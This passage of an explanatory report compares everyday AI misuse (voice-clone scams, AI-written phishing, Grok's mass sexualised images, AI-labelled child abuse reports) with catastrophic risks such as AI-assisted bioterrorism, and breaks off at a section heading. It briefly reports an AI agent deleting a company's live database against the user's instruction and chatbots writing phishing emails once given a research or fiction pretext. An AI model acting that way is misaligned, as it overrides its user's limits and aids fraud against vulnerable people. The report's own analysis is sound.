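# Everyday AI misuse and catastrophic AI risk: how to divide safety effort between them

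## What are the two kinds of harm, and why must they be weighed against each other?

People can misuse artificial intelligence (AI) to do harm on two very different scales. Every day, many people use AI tools for fraud, harassment and sexual abuse, and each act hurts one person or a few. Someone might also use AI to cause a disaster that kills many thousands. AI companies, governments and funders of safety work can put only limited effort into preventing harm, so they have to decide how to divide it between the two kinds.

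*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a case of everyday AI misuse in Martinez, California, in May 2026. Deborah Del Mastro answered a call from an unknown number. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. Her daughter had been at work the whole time. Voice-cloning software can produce a convincing copy from as little as three seconds of speech, which scammers can take from a video on social media.

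The second kind of harm has no such case yet, so this example is hypothetical. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) considers one to five people who want to start an epidemic and take no direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Today they would very probably fail because the work is too hard for them. In the scenario, a future AI system supplies the skills they lack, and the virus spreads. Righetti defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years, and estimates that an outbreak that takes hold would kill around 2.5 million.

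Del Mastro's loss is an example of *distributed misuse*, the harmful use of AI by many people, where each act does limited harm but the harm adds up. The epidemic is an example of *concentrated catastrophic risk*, the chance of a single AI-enabled event or chain of events that does enormous harm. The threshold for "catastrophic" is a matter of convention. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) reserve the word for risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, a far higher bar than Righetti's 10,000 deaths.

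In both cases a person means to do harm, unlike in accidents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. AI systems can also cause harm by mistake, with no adversary involved. In July 2025, for example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. Other harm occurs even though the system works as its makers planned. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) uses the term "integration harm" for unintended harm that results from using a system in a particular setting.

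The boundaries between categories are unclear in two cases. The first is "harm by design", which Hoffmann separates from misuse, where the developer wants the harm as much as the user does, as with apps that turn an ordinary photograph of a woman into a pornographic one. Distributed misuse includes both, and the distinction hardly affects a count of victims, but it matters for prevention because a developer who sells the harm has no reason to block it. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, possibly without any user intending harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, classifies loss of control as a malfunction and biological weapons as malicious use. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) puts loss of control and the spread of dangerous capabilities under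 a single heading, "Catastrophic and Existential Risks". A figure for "AI catastrophe" may therefore include disasters without an attacker, and a fair comparison with everyday misuse must first check whether it does.

### Expected harm, and what it leaves out

The usual way to compare a frequent small harm with a rare large one is to compute the *expected harm* of each, which is the sum of the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. Kaplan and Garrick's *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) uses the same two quantities, treating a risk as a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a consequence. Expected harm reduces that list to one number.

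Suppose scammers take $1,000 from each of a million people in one year. The harm is 1,000,000 × $1,000, or $1 billion. Suppose the same year also carries a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm from the disaster is 0.001 × $1 trillion, which is also $1 billion. On this measure, the two deserve equal concern.

The yearly cost of the scams is much more predictable than that of the disaster, though. Suppose the million scams come from ten million independent attempts, each with a one-in-ten chance of success. The yearly total would then nearly always fall within $3 million of $1 billion. (Real scams are less independent, because a better cloning tool helps all the scammers at once.) The disaster costs nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and a trillion dollars in the other one. A government can plan a budget around the scams and see within a year or two whether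 its measures work, but it may spend for decades on preventing the disaster and never learn whether the money helped.

The scam figure is also much more certain than the disaster figure. Researchers can count scams with a survey, and if they are off by half, the true figure is $500 million or $1.5 billion. They can only estimate the chance of a disaster that has not happened. If the real chance is 0.01%, the expected harm drops to $100 million; if it is 1%, the expected harm rises to $10 billion. A decade without a disaster would be unsurprising either way. Righetti's own 90% range for the AI-assisted epidemic runs from 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year, a factor of about 250. The World Internet Conference finds the same imbalance across the field, with many recorded incidents of misuse and crime, while the evidence on catastrophe comes mainly from tests of what models can do and expert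 judgement.

The two kinds of harm also differ in how reversible they are. Del Mastro does not expect to get her money back, but when a million scattered people lose $1,000 each, the banks, courts and relatives who might help them are still there. A large enough disaster could destroy those sources of help too. This is only a tendency, since some distributed misuse also does permanent damage, such as a suicide that follows an extortion threat.

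The two kinds of harm also differ in who suffers them. A phone scam harms the person who answers, and $1,000 means far more to some people than to others. An epidemic affects people who have never used AI and, if it is bad enough, people not yet born. *Prometheus unbound*, a German study of how to evaluate risks, takes these differences into account. Besides probability and damage, it lists the remaining uncertainty, how widely the damage spreads, how long it lasts and whether anyone can restore the earlier state.

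According to SATW, the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, many people consider it inappropriate to multiply probability by damage when the damage would be very high, however rare the event. SATW gives the nuclear sector as an example. Giving one large disaster more weight than many small harms with the same total is called *catastrophe aversion*. People disagree about whether it is wisdom or a bias.

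To add deaths and dollars together, analysts convert deaths into money using the *value of a statistical life*, the amount they assign to preventing one expected death. Righetti equates 12,000 additional expected deaths a year with roughly $100 billion, which implies a little over $8 million per death. A different value would change how the harm from fraud compares with the harm from epidemics, even if the expected deaths and financial losses stayed the same.

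### How much of the harm AI adds

Neither total shows what harm a safety team could prevent. To estimate that, the team needs to know the *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools, such as a search engine. Uplift depends on the person. A trained virologist may gain little from a model's explanations, while a beginner may gain a lot but still be unable to cause the harm. The real risk therefore depends on whom the tools help most, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* puts it.

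*AI-involved harm* is any harm in which AI was used, and *AI-caused harm* is the part of it that would not have happened without AI. Most statistics measure AI-involved harm. Arshad cites a Gallup survey of American adults in which 12% of the reported scams involved AI or a deepfake (a synthetic recording or image of a real person), and adds that this may be too low because victims do not always realise AI was used. The figure could just as well overstate AI-caused harm, because some scams might have worked without AI. For example, an accomplice sobbing on the phone might also have got the $5,400 from Del Mastro.

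Hoffmann's test for AI harm is a "chain of harm", a direct link between the system's behaviour and the damage. This rules out coincidence, but it does not show that the damage would have been avoided without AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is difficult to tell how much AI adds to the overall risk from this sort of crime, because there is so little systematic data. AI's contribution is easier to isolate in the hypothetical epidemic. Righetti estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year without the new AI abilities and 14,000 with them, so AI would account for 12,000, though that figure depends on two guesses.

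Past averages can also mislead. In a *heavy-tailed distribution*, a few very large events make up much of the total, so an average from a record that contains none of them will greatly understate the expected harm. Epidemics are the standard example. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 50 and 100 million people. Fraud also produces a few very large losses, though they are less extreme. In 2024 criminals used deepfakes of colleagues on a video call to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into paying out about $25.6 million, roughly 4,700 times Del Mastro's loss.

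The next dollar should go where it has the highest *marginal return*, meaning the most harm prevented per extra unit of money, staff time or computing power. The size of a problem is a poor guide to this. When Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, assessed six voice-cloning products in 2025, four of the companies asked users only to tick a box confirming that they had the right to clone the voice. At one of those companies, the first engineer to work on a proper consent check might prevent a good deal of fraud, and the twentieth probably much less. Returns diminish in work on biological risk too, so the better investment can change as work proceeds, even if the size of each problem stays the same.

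### What is scarce, and who decides

The two kinds of harm must be weighed against each other because safety effort is limited. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, states that governance resources and public attention are limited and that trade-offs have to be made.

Work on the two kinds of harm draws on the same limited staff, computing power and research time. A specialist who spends the month on a filter for scam messages cannot spend it testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Many *safeguards* (measures that stop or limit misuse of a model, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans) use computing power continuously. A company that runs a second model to check every conversation, for example, needs chips that could otherwise serve customers or train the next system. Research time is limited because a protective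 method is of little use if it arrives after the model that needed it. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that very powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they favour measures that developers can quickly add to the way they already build models.

Political attention is harder to measure, but a legislature that spends a session on deepfakes has less left for pandemics, and vice versa. Users' patience is also limited. A student who asks an honest question about viruses and gets a refusal may tolerate it once or twice before looking for a less cautious product. Each safeguard that blocks innocent requests uses up some of that patience, whichever kind of harm it guards against.

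Many different parties decide how safety effort is divided. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names developers, governments, communities and individuals among those whose decisions will shape where AI goes. Developers have the most direct control. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a *frontier safety framework*, a written policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it does when a model has them. Such risk management was still largely voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law. A developer that releases an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, makes much of its decision permanently, because it can no longer monitor or restrict the model's use. Families make decisions on a much smaller scale. The marketing researcher whom Arshad interviewed advises them to agree on a code word, which costs nothing.

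All of them face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma": if they act early, they may adopt measures that fail or do damage, and if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed. The dilemma is mild for fraud, since evidence comes in every day, but severe for catastrophe, since only the catastrophe itself would provide proof.

There are three broad positions on what to do about this. Some people would put catastrophe first because they think society can learn from a wave of scams and correct course, but may not get a second chance after the worst disasters. Others would put present harm first because its victims already exist. They also point to Hoffmann's finding, from incident records, that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly connected to how capable a model is, so monitoring only the most powerful systems misses much of the damage. A third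 group thinks the choice is largely false, since the same monitoring, incident reporting and access controls can work against both scammers and would-be mass killers.

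## How much money is lost to fraud committed with AI?

Available figures for US losses to AI-involved fraud in 2025 range from about $0.9 billion to $8.2 billion, though neither figure measures losses caused by AI. The lower figure is the total lost by people who mentioned AI in complaints to the FBI. The higher one comes from a survey that relied on victims to judge whether the scammer used AI.

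### What the American figures count

Victims of online crime can report it to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. Complaints labeled "AI Related" made up 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) and $893 million of the losses (4.3%). The FBI first used this label in 2025, so there are no earlier figures to compare.

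The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. It would cover a father who heard a clone of his son's voice, but also someone who put his savings into a fake "AI trading" platform run entirely by people. Cases like the second could make up much of the $893 million total, because investment scams account for $632 million of it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports for the same year, with losses of $15.9 billion. Investment scams accounted for about half of that, $7.9 billion. The FTC's database pools reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Adding the two federal totals together could therefore count some losses twice.

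Most victims appear in neither. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), the survey behind the 12% figure that Arshad cites, asked 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026 whether a scammer had deceived them into losing money during 2025. Six percent said yes, which scales up to an estimated 15.1 million people. Only 13% of the scams that respondents described had reached the FTC or federal law enforcement. Gallup then estimated the total loss by multiplying the share of adults who were victims, the adult population and the mean loss:

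5.8% × 267.2 million × $4,371 ≈ $68 billion

The $4,371 figure is the mean loss for respondents who were scammed themselves. Gallup also reports a mean of $5,578, which includes scams on other members of the household. Multiplying $5,578 by 15.1 million victims to get $84 billion is a mistake, because the two figures describe different groups.

The $68 billion is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from $33 billion to $114 billion. It depends on the answers of about 300 people, most of whom lost little, while a few lost tens of thousands of dollars. One or two more large losses in the sample would move the mean noticeably. Gallup also asked only about each household's most expensive scam, which makes the total too low, but the total includes money that victims later got back, and about a third of them recovered at least some.

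Other estimates scale up the losses in complaints to account for unreported fraud. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) multiplies every FBI figure by 7.1 to estimate the true total, because about 14% of fraud victims in a 2017 government survey, or one in seven, had reported the crime to law enforcement. This turns $20.877 billion into $148.2 billion and the $893 million for AI into $6.3 billion.

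This method assumes that unreported scams cost as much as reported ones, but Gallup found that victims reported 3% of scams under $125 to federal authorities, 11% of those between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of those of $2,000 or more. Unreported scams are mostly small, so a flat multiplier overstates unreported losses. If 13% of scams reach federal authorities, a flat multiplier would be 7.7, but Gallup's $68 billion total is only 4.3 times the losses reported to the FTC.

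The 14% also introduces an error in the other direction, because it covers reports to any law enforcement body, and many people who call the local police never file a complaint with the FBI. Winters (2026), speaking for the federation in *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing*, put true losses at 7 to 25 times the reported amount. At 25 times, the AI figure would be $22 billion. This estimate should not carry much weight, since it can more than triple depending on the multiplier.

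The federation's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), also states that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". That amount is not additional, because the FBI's overall total already includes its AI complaints.

| Source | Method | All scams, 2025 | AI-involved part |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Complaints to IC3 | $20.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
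| FTC | Reports pooled from many sources | $15.9 billion | No figure |
| Consumer Federation of America | FBI losses × 7.1 | $148.2 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Gallup | Survey of 5,173 adults | $68 billion | $8.2 billion, if AI scams cost the average amount |

The House Financial Services Committee (2026) gives a still larger total, writing that the $15.9 billion rises to an estimated $196 billion after adjusting for victims who do not report. The two figures seem to come from different years. *What a fool I was* (Fortune, 2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and Frontline, attributes an estimate of close to $200 billion to the FTC and dates it to 2024, when reported losses were a little over $12 billion. Whichever year it covers, the estimate is far above the top of Gallup's interval.

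Forecasts and surveys from companies that sell protection against fraud deserve more suspicion than any of these. Çelebi (2026), in *AI-powered scams drove surge in fraud attempts during 2025*, reports a forecast by the security company F-Secure that over half of Americans would fall victim to fraud in 2025. Gallup found 6%, or 10% if the victim could be anyone in the household. F-Secure may be using a much wider definition of a victim. The results depend heavily on what is counted as fraud, and a company with a product to sell can choose whichever measure it likes. In Gallup's survey, 24% of adults had lost money to a scam as adults and 41% faced an attempted scam every day. In the poll that accompanied the Associated Press investigation, 98% suspected that scammers had targeted them.

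Gallup's funders, which include JPMorganChase, AT&T and Meta, also have interests. The Consumer Federation of America is suing Meta over scam advertisements. But both organisations publish their calculations, so readers can redo them with other assumptions.

### From $0.9 billion to $8.2 billion

The lowest estimate in the range is the FBI's $893 million. It probably understates AI-involved losses, because it leaves out victims who did not complain or who complained without noticing the AI. The true total could still be lower, however, because it takes little for a complaint to be labeled as AI-related.

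The highest estimate uses Gallup's survey. Respondents said that 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake, and 12% of the $68 billion lost to scams is about $8.2 billion. This assumes that AI scams cost victims the same on average as other scams. Gallup gives no separate average for AI scams, and the 12% represents fewer than 60 scams in the survey.

The FBI's data cast some doubt on that assumption. The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, against $20,699 for all complaints. If the same ratio held among Gallup's victims, the AI-involved total would be nearly $16 billion. But most of the gap arises because people mention AI more often in complaints about expensive kinds of scam. Investment fraud, the most expensive common type, makes up 19% of AI-related complaints and only 7% of all complaints. Compared with the average for the same type of scam, AI-related losses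 were about 22% higher in investment fraud and about a quarter lower in romance scams and fake technical support. So there is no good reason to double the estimate or to rely heavily on the average.

The uncertainty in Gallup's total matters at least as much. Taking 12% of each end of its interval gives $4 billion and $13.7 billion. Applying the FBI's AI share of losses, 4.3%, to Gallup's $68 billion gives $2.9 billion, which is inside the earlier range. The estimates could be summarized as "a few billion dollars a year", for one country.

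### How AI changes the economics of a scam

A scammer's expected profit from each target is the chance that the target pays, multiplied by the amount, minus the cost of the attempt. Suppose a worker who earns $2 an hour needs half an hour to research someone and write a convincing personal message, so each attempt costs $1. If one target in 2,000 pays $500, the scheme brings in an average of 25 cents per target and loses 75 cents. If software writes the same message for one cent, the scheme earns 24 cents per target, or $240,000 from a million people. The software makes many more people profitable to target, even though the message is no more persuasive.

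Clumsy spelling used to give many fraudulent emails away, so gangs targeting Americans also needed someone who wrote good English. In Consumers' Checkbook's *Cyber Criminals Are Using A.I. to Supercharge Their Scams*, Brett Johnson, a convicted cybercriminal who now works as a security consultant, describes black-market chatbots such as "FraudGPT". They write clean phishing emails (messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password) for criminals with few technical skills.

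Cloned voices and faked video let scammers exploit the trust a victim already has in someone else. The FBI describes investment clubs that use AI-generated videos of celebrities and chief executives, and job applicants who fake their voices in online interviews to get into a company's network. "Distress" scams like the one on Deborah Del Mastro are the most frightening of these uses, but victims reported losing a little over $5 million to them, under 1% of the AI-related total.

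The largest sums are at stake in long conversations. Fortune reported that Simon, a widower, lost $800,000 over a few months to "Emily", whom he had met online. Reporters traced the money to a compound in Myanmar and found hundreds of pages of conversations between Simon and "Emily". Keeping up such conversations takes labor, and the House Financial Services Committee estimates that up to 300,000 trafficked workers are in such compounds. A chatbot could do much of the typing, and the FBI says scammers already use AI to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each victim.

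### What experiments have found

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI-written phishing. The researchers sent emails to 101 volunteers in four groups and recorded who clicked on the link. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click, and emails that human experts had tailored to each person got 54%. An AI system that searched the web for each target and wrote the email by itself also got 54%, and with some human help it got 56%. With about 25 people per group on average, the difference between 54% and 56% is meaningless, but the gap between 12% and 54% is large.

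The important result for the cost of fraud is that the AI system matched the experts while doing the work for almost nothing. Its background research on the targets was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable against a large audience. A criminal using AI works faster, and one who could otherwise send only the generic email also succeeds much more often.

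In 2025 Reuters worked with Heiding on a test closer to real fraud. Reporters asked ordinary commercial chatbots to write phishing emails aimed at older people. Some refused at first but complied when the reporters offered a pretext, such as research or a novel. The team sent a selection of the emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. That is far below 54%, but these emails were not tailored to each recipient. The test shows that widely available products could produce usable scam material in 2025, but without human-written emails for comparison, it does not show how much they helped scammers.

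In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel and colleagues (2025) studied the slow kind of scam that caught Simon. They interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of scam operations and concluded that 87% of the labour was routine conversation that a language model could take over. They also had volunteers chat for a week with either a human or an AI agent, without knowing which. At the end, 46% of those who had talked to the AI did what their partner asked, against 18% of those who had talked to a human. If larger studies confirm this result, AI may make these scams more effective as well as cheaper.

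None of these experiments measured stolen money, for ethical reasons. Most people who click on a link do not go on to send money, and a bank or relative may stop those who try. The experiments show that AI can do the work of a scammer, but a click rate cannot be converted into a share of the $68 billion.

### How much of it would have happened without AI

Victims' reports cannot settle how much money is lost to AI fraud, because victims often do not notice the AI in a scam and may also suspect it where there was none. The FBI treats the gap between the $632 million in AI-related investment losses and the more than $8 billion in all investment losses as evidence that many victims do not realise AI was involved, but the gap is just as consistent with most investment scams using no AI, or using it only for minor tasks such as translation. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime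 stats* is also wrong to call the $632 million "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, since a report only has to mention AI to be counted.

The timing of the rise is not clear evidence that AI caused it either. Losses reported to the FBI went from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $6.9 billion in 2021 and $10.3 billion in 2022. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, and over the next three years losses rose to $12.5 billion, $16.6 billion and $20.9 billion. In percentage terms, losses grew faster before ChatGPT (64% and 49% a year) than after it (between 21% and 33%), but the yearly increase in dollars has been somewhat larger since, on average. Whether growth sped up after ChatGPT depends on which measure is used, so these figures are not good evidence either way.

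Fraud has also grown for other reasons. Cryptocurrency lets victims send money abroad quickly and makes the recipient hard to identify. Complaints involving it account for $11.4 billion of the FBI's 2025 total, more than twelve times the AI-related losses. The FTC attributes part of the latest rise to a sharp increase in the number of people who reported losing $100,000 or more. AI may have helped scammers find and persuade those people, but so did dating apps, social media advertising and the growth of the scam compounds.

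UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, counted about £1.17 billion stolen through fraud in 2024, almost unchanged from 2023. Losses reported to the FBI rose by a third in the same year. The two totals are not equivalent, because the British data come from banks and the FBI's come from victims. But criminals could use the same chatbots against people in both countries, so AI alone cannot explain why only the American total rose sharply.

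Defenders use AI too. Banks have long used machine learning to detect unusual payments, and the same models that write phishing emails can recognise them. In the 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, one commercial model caught 97% of the phishing emails without flagging a legitimate one. The rate would be lower in practice because real criminals adapt to filters. Visa figures reported by Chain Store Age suggest how they adapt. Fraud involving device tokens, the codes that stand in for a card number on a phone, fell by 9.6% in the second half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, while criminals turned increasingly to deceiving people. Visa is reporting on its own security, but the pattern is plausible because a customer who has been persuaded to send money can pass the technical checks.

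No proper estimate exists of the losses AI causes. If a quarter of the AI-involved losses would not have happened without AI, the range is $0.2 billion to $2 billion, and if half would not have, it is $0.4 billion to $4.1 billion. No study supports one of these fractions over the other. The experiments suggest that the fraction is well above zero and is likely to grow as software takes over the long conversations. However, the use of up to 300,000 forced workers shows that criminals could run the same scams at great scale with human labour.

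### What the victims lose besides the stolen money

Dollar totals also understate the harm to victims. After Emily disappeared, Simon had to repay $185,000 he had borrowed, and he owed tens of thousands of dollars in tax on the retirement savings he had withdrawn for her. Another scammer then offered to recover his money for a fee. Of the 58 victims the reporters interviewed, several had contemplated suicide and two had attempted it. The House committee describes an 82-year-old man, Dennis Jones, who killed himself after an online friend took his life savings.

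Those are extreme cases, but harm beyond the money is common. In Gallup's survey, 73% of people in affected households said the scam had damaged their mental health or wellbeing, and 21% called it a severe financial hardship. Poorer households suffered more financially, with 58% of those with incomes under $80,000 reporting severe or moderate hardship. *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Malek Ash, 2026) reports that people without a bachelor's degree were also more likely to be victims, at 7% compared with 4% of graduates. Gallup interviewed one woman in her sixties who had lost $100 to a fake job offer when her household was already relying on food pantries.

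## How much harassment and sexual abuse is committed with AI?

No single figure exists for the sexual abuse and harassment that people commit with AI, because researchers measure it in images, reports, offenders or victims, which can't sensibly be added together as fraud losses can. The individual counts are still large. Around New Year 2026, the chatbot Grok produced between 1.8 million and 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks. Surveys in 11 countries suggest that at least 1.2 million children had pictures of themselves turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. Almost all the counts concern sexual images, and comparable figures for AI-written threats or insults are hard to find.

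### Three million images in eleven days

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Users can reply to someone's photo on X and ask Grok to change it, and the result appears publicly in the same thread. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X introduced a feature for altering photos of real people. Users asked Grok to undress women and children, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually.

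People made fake nudes long before Grok, but it took more work. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, describe the four steps: find a capable tool, upload a picture of the victim, generate the fake in private, and post it somewhere else. On X, one public reply replaced all four steps, often using a photo the victim had posted there herself.

Demand for Grok's images rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared one of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days starting that day, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

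To find out how many were sexual, the reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. Their deliberately cautious estimate was that 41% of the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. It classified 12,995 of these (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to 3,002,712. It also found 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to 23,338. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's results.

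Each image in the sample represents about 231 images on X. Because the sample contains 20,000 images, the 3 million total could be off by only about 30,000 either way from sampling error. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on 101 images, and sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The 3 million estimate depends far more on the definition of "sexualised" than on chance. CCDH included any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It counted men too, so Musk's bikini picture would qualify. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out that CCDH also did not assess whether the people shown had consented. The 3 million is therefore not a count of victims or crimes.

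Some later accounts don't make this distinction. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) says that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). But a picture of a child in swimwear could meet CCDH's definition without being illegal, and 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum.

A separate analysis supports the general scale. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of more than 20,000 Grok images contained people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. The 53% figure is between the Times's 41%, which covers only women, and CCDH's 65%.

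The timing is much better evidence that AI caused the harm than anything in the fraud data. Even if all 311,762 of the earlier images had been sexual, 1.8 million would be nearly six times as many. If Grok had refused, some users would have found another tool, but probably not most. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. Videos take more work than still images, but 1.8 million is about 42 times as many.

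### How long xAI took to respond

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January Grok's account had posted that there were "lapses in safeguards" and that urgent fixes were under way. The chatbot runs that account, so the post is weak evidence of what xAI's staff were doing. On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation on the platform to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January it added technical limits against undressing people. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, the new rule barred all users, paying or not, from using Grok's X account to put real people into revealing clothing.

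The first restriction came ten days after the launch and the broader one after sixteen. At the average rate in CCDH's estimate, each day of delay meant about 270,000 more sexualised images. Removal was also slow, with 29% of the sexualised images of children that CCDH found still online on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

The new limits also had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that its separate app and website still made sexual images in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on the platform.

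Fontana and colleagues measured what remained on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok and analysed the 50,041 in which Grok had made an image that they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these conversations as abusive, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of those analysed. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding these lowers the share to 2.94%, although nobody can verify consent from a conversation on X.

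Abuse did not necessarily fall from 65% of images to 3%, because Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition than CCDH. They counted only conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied. They also had to exclude 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared, perhaps because X had removed them. Even if all of those were abusive, the rate would still be under 6%.

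The study's 1,526 known cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases. Banning those nine would have prevented that fifth, at least until they opened new accounts. About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. The model classed 23% of the targets as private individuals, but that share is very rough because the model was right about a person's public role only 52% of the time.

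According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. With a team that small, a few more people might have prevented a lot of harm. But staffing may not have been the main problem, since Vergnolle argues that xAI removed safeguards or never built them for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If managers had decided to accept the risk, more safety staff could not have fixed it.

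Regulators have responded much more slowly than the images appeared. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened a case on 12 January, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) showed the case still open in mid-October, with no finding. The European Commission had not decided its case by early December, when an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect.

### What the child abuse figures count

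Suppose a boy uses an app to make 200 sexual pictures of two classmates and shares them in a group chat, and three people report him. This case has one offender, two victims, 200 images and three reports, so someone who mistakes one count for another could be wrong by a factor of 200.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse material online and works to get it removed, counts AI-generated abuse material both by item and by report. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, 14% more than the year before. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts the reports containing such material, which rose from 193 to 491 in the same year, an increase of 154%. Both growth rates are correct because the average report contained fewer items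 than the year before.

The newest figures show faster growth. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. (The 2025 figure of 8,029 is higher because it includes videos.) The 40% in the headline compares six months with twelve, so if the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be 2.8 times that of 2025.

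These counts include only what IWF's analysts found, so the total must be larger, and part of any rise may come from better searching. The counts also do not show how many children are affected. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators make large sets of images of the same child.

A much larger number comes from the United States, where online companies must report suspected CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon alone made 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. Without those, the increase from 2024 to 2025 is about sixfold instead of 22-fold.

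Amazon checked the data it uses to train AI models, much of which comes from the public web, and reported the suspected CSAM it found. This was mostly known material, not material generated by a model. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company said it knew of no case in which its models had generated CSAM. Amazon's reports did not say where the files came from, so NCMEC could not act on them.

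The reporting form made the confusion worse. It had a single checkbox for generative AI, which companies could tick for an old photograph in training data, a new AI-made image, or a text prompt asking for one, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Techdirt, a technology news site, reported that nearly 80% of the AI-labelled reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated material. For months, press coverage treated these reports as evidence of AI-made abuse on a huge scale.

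According to NCMEC's *The work never stops*, a little over 7,000 of the 1.5 million reports in 2025, about 0.5%, concerned users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM, the category closest to what most readers would expect. About 30,000 more concerned users who had tried to generate such material from uploads. Both figures may be too low, because a company that does not look for abuse has nothing to report. Amazon searched its data and filed a million reports, but a rival that filed none might have just as much of the material.

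### How many children are affected

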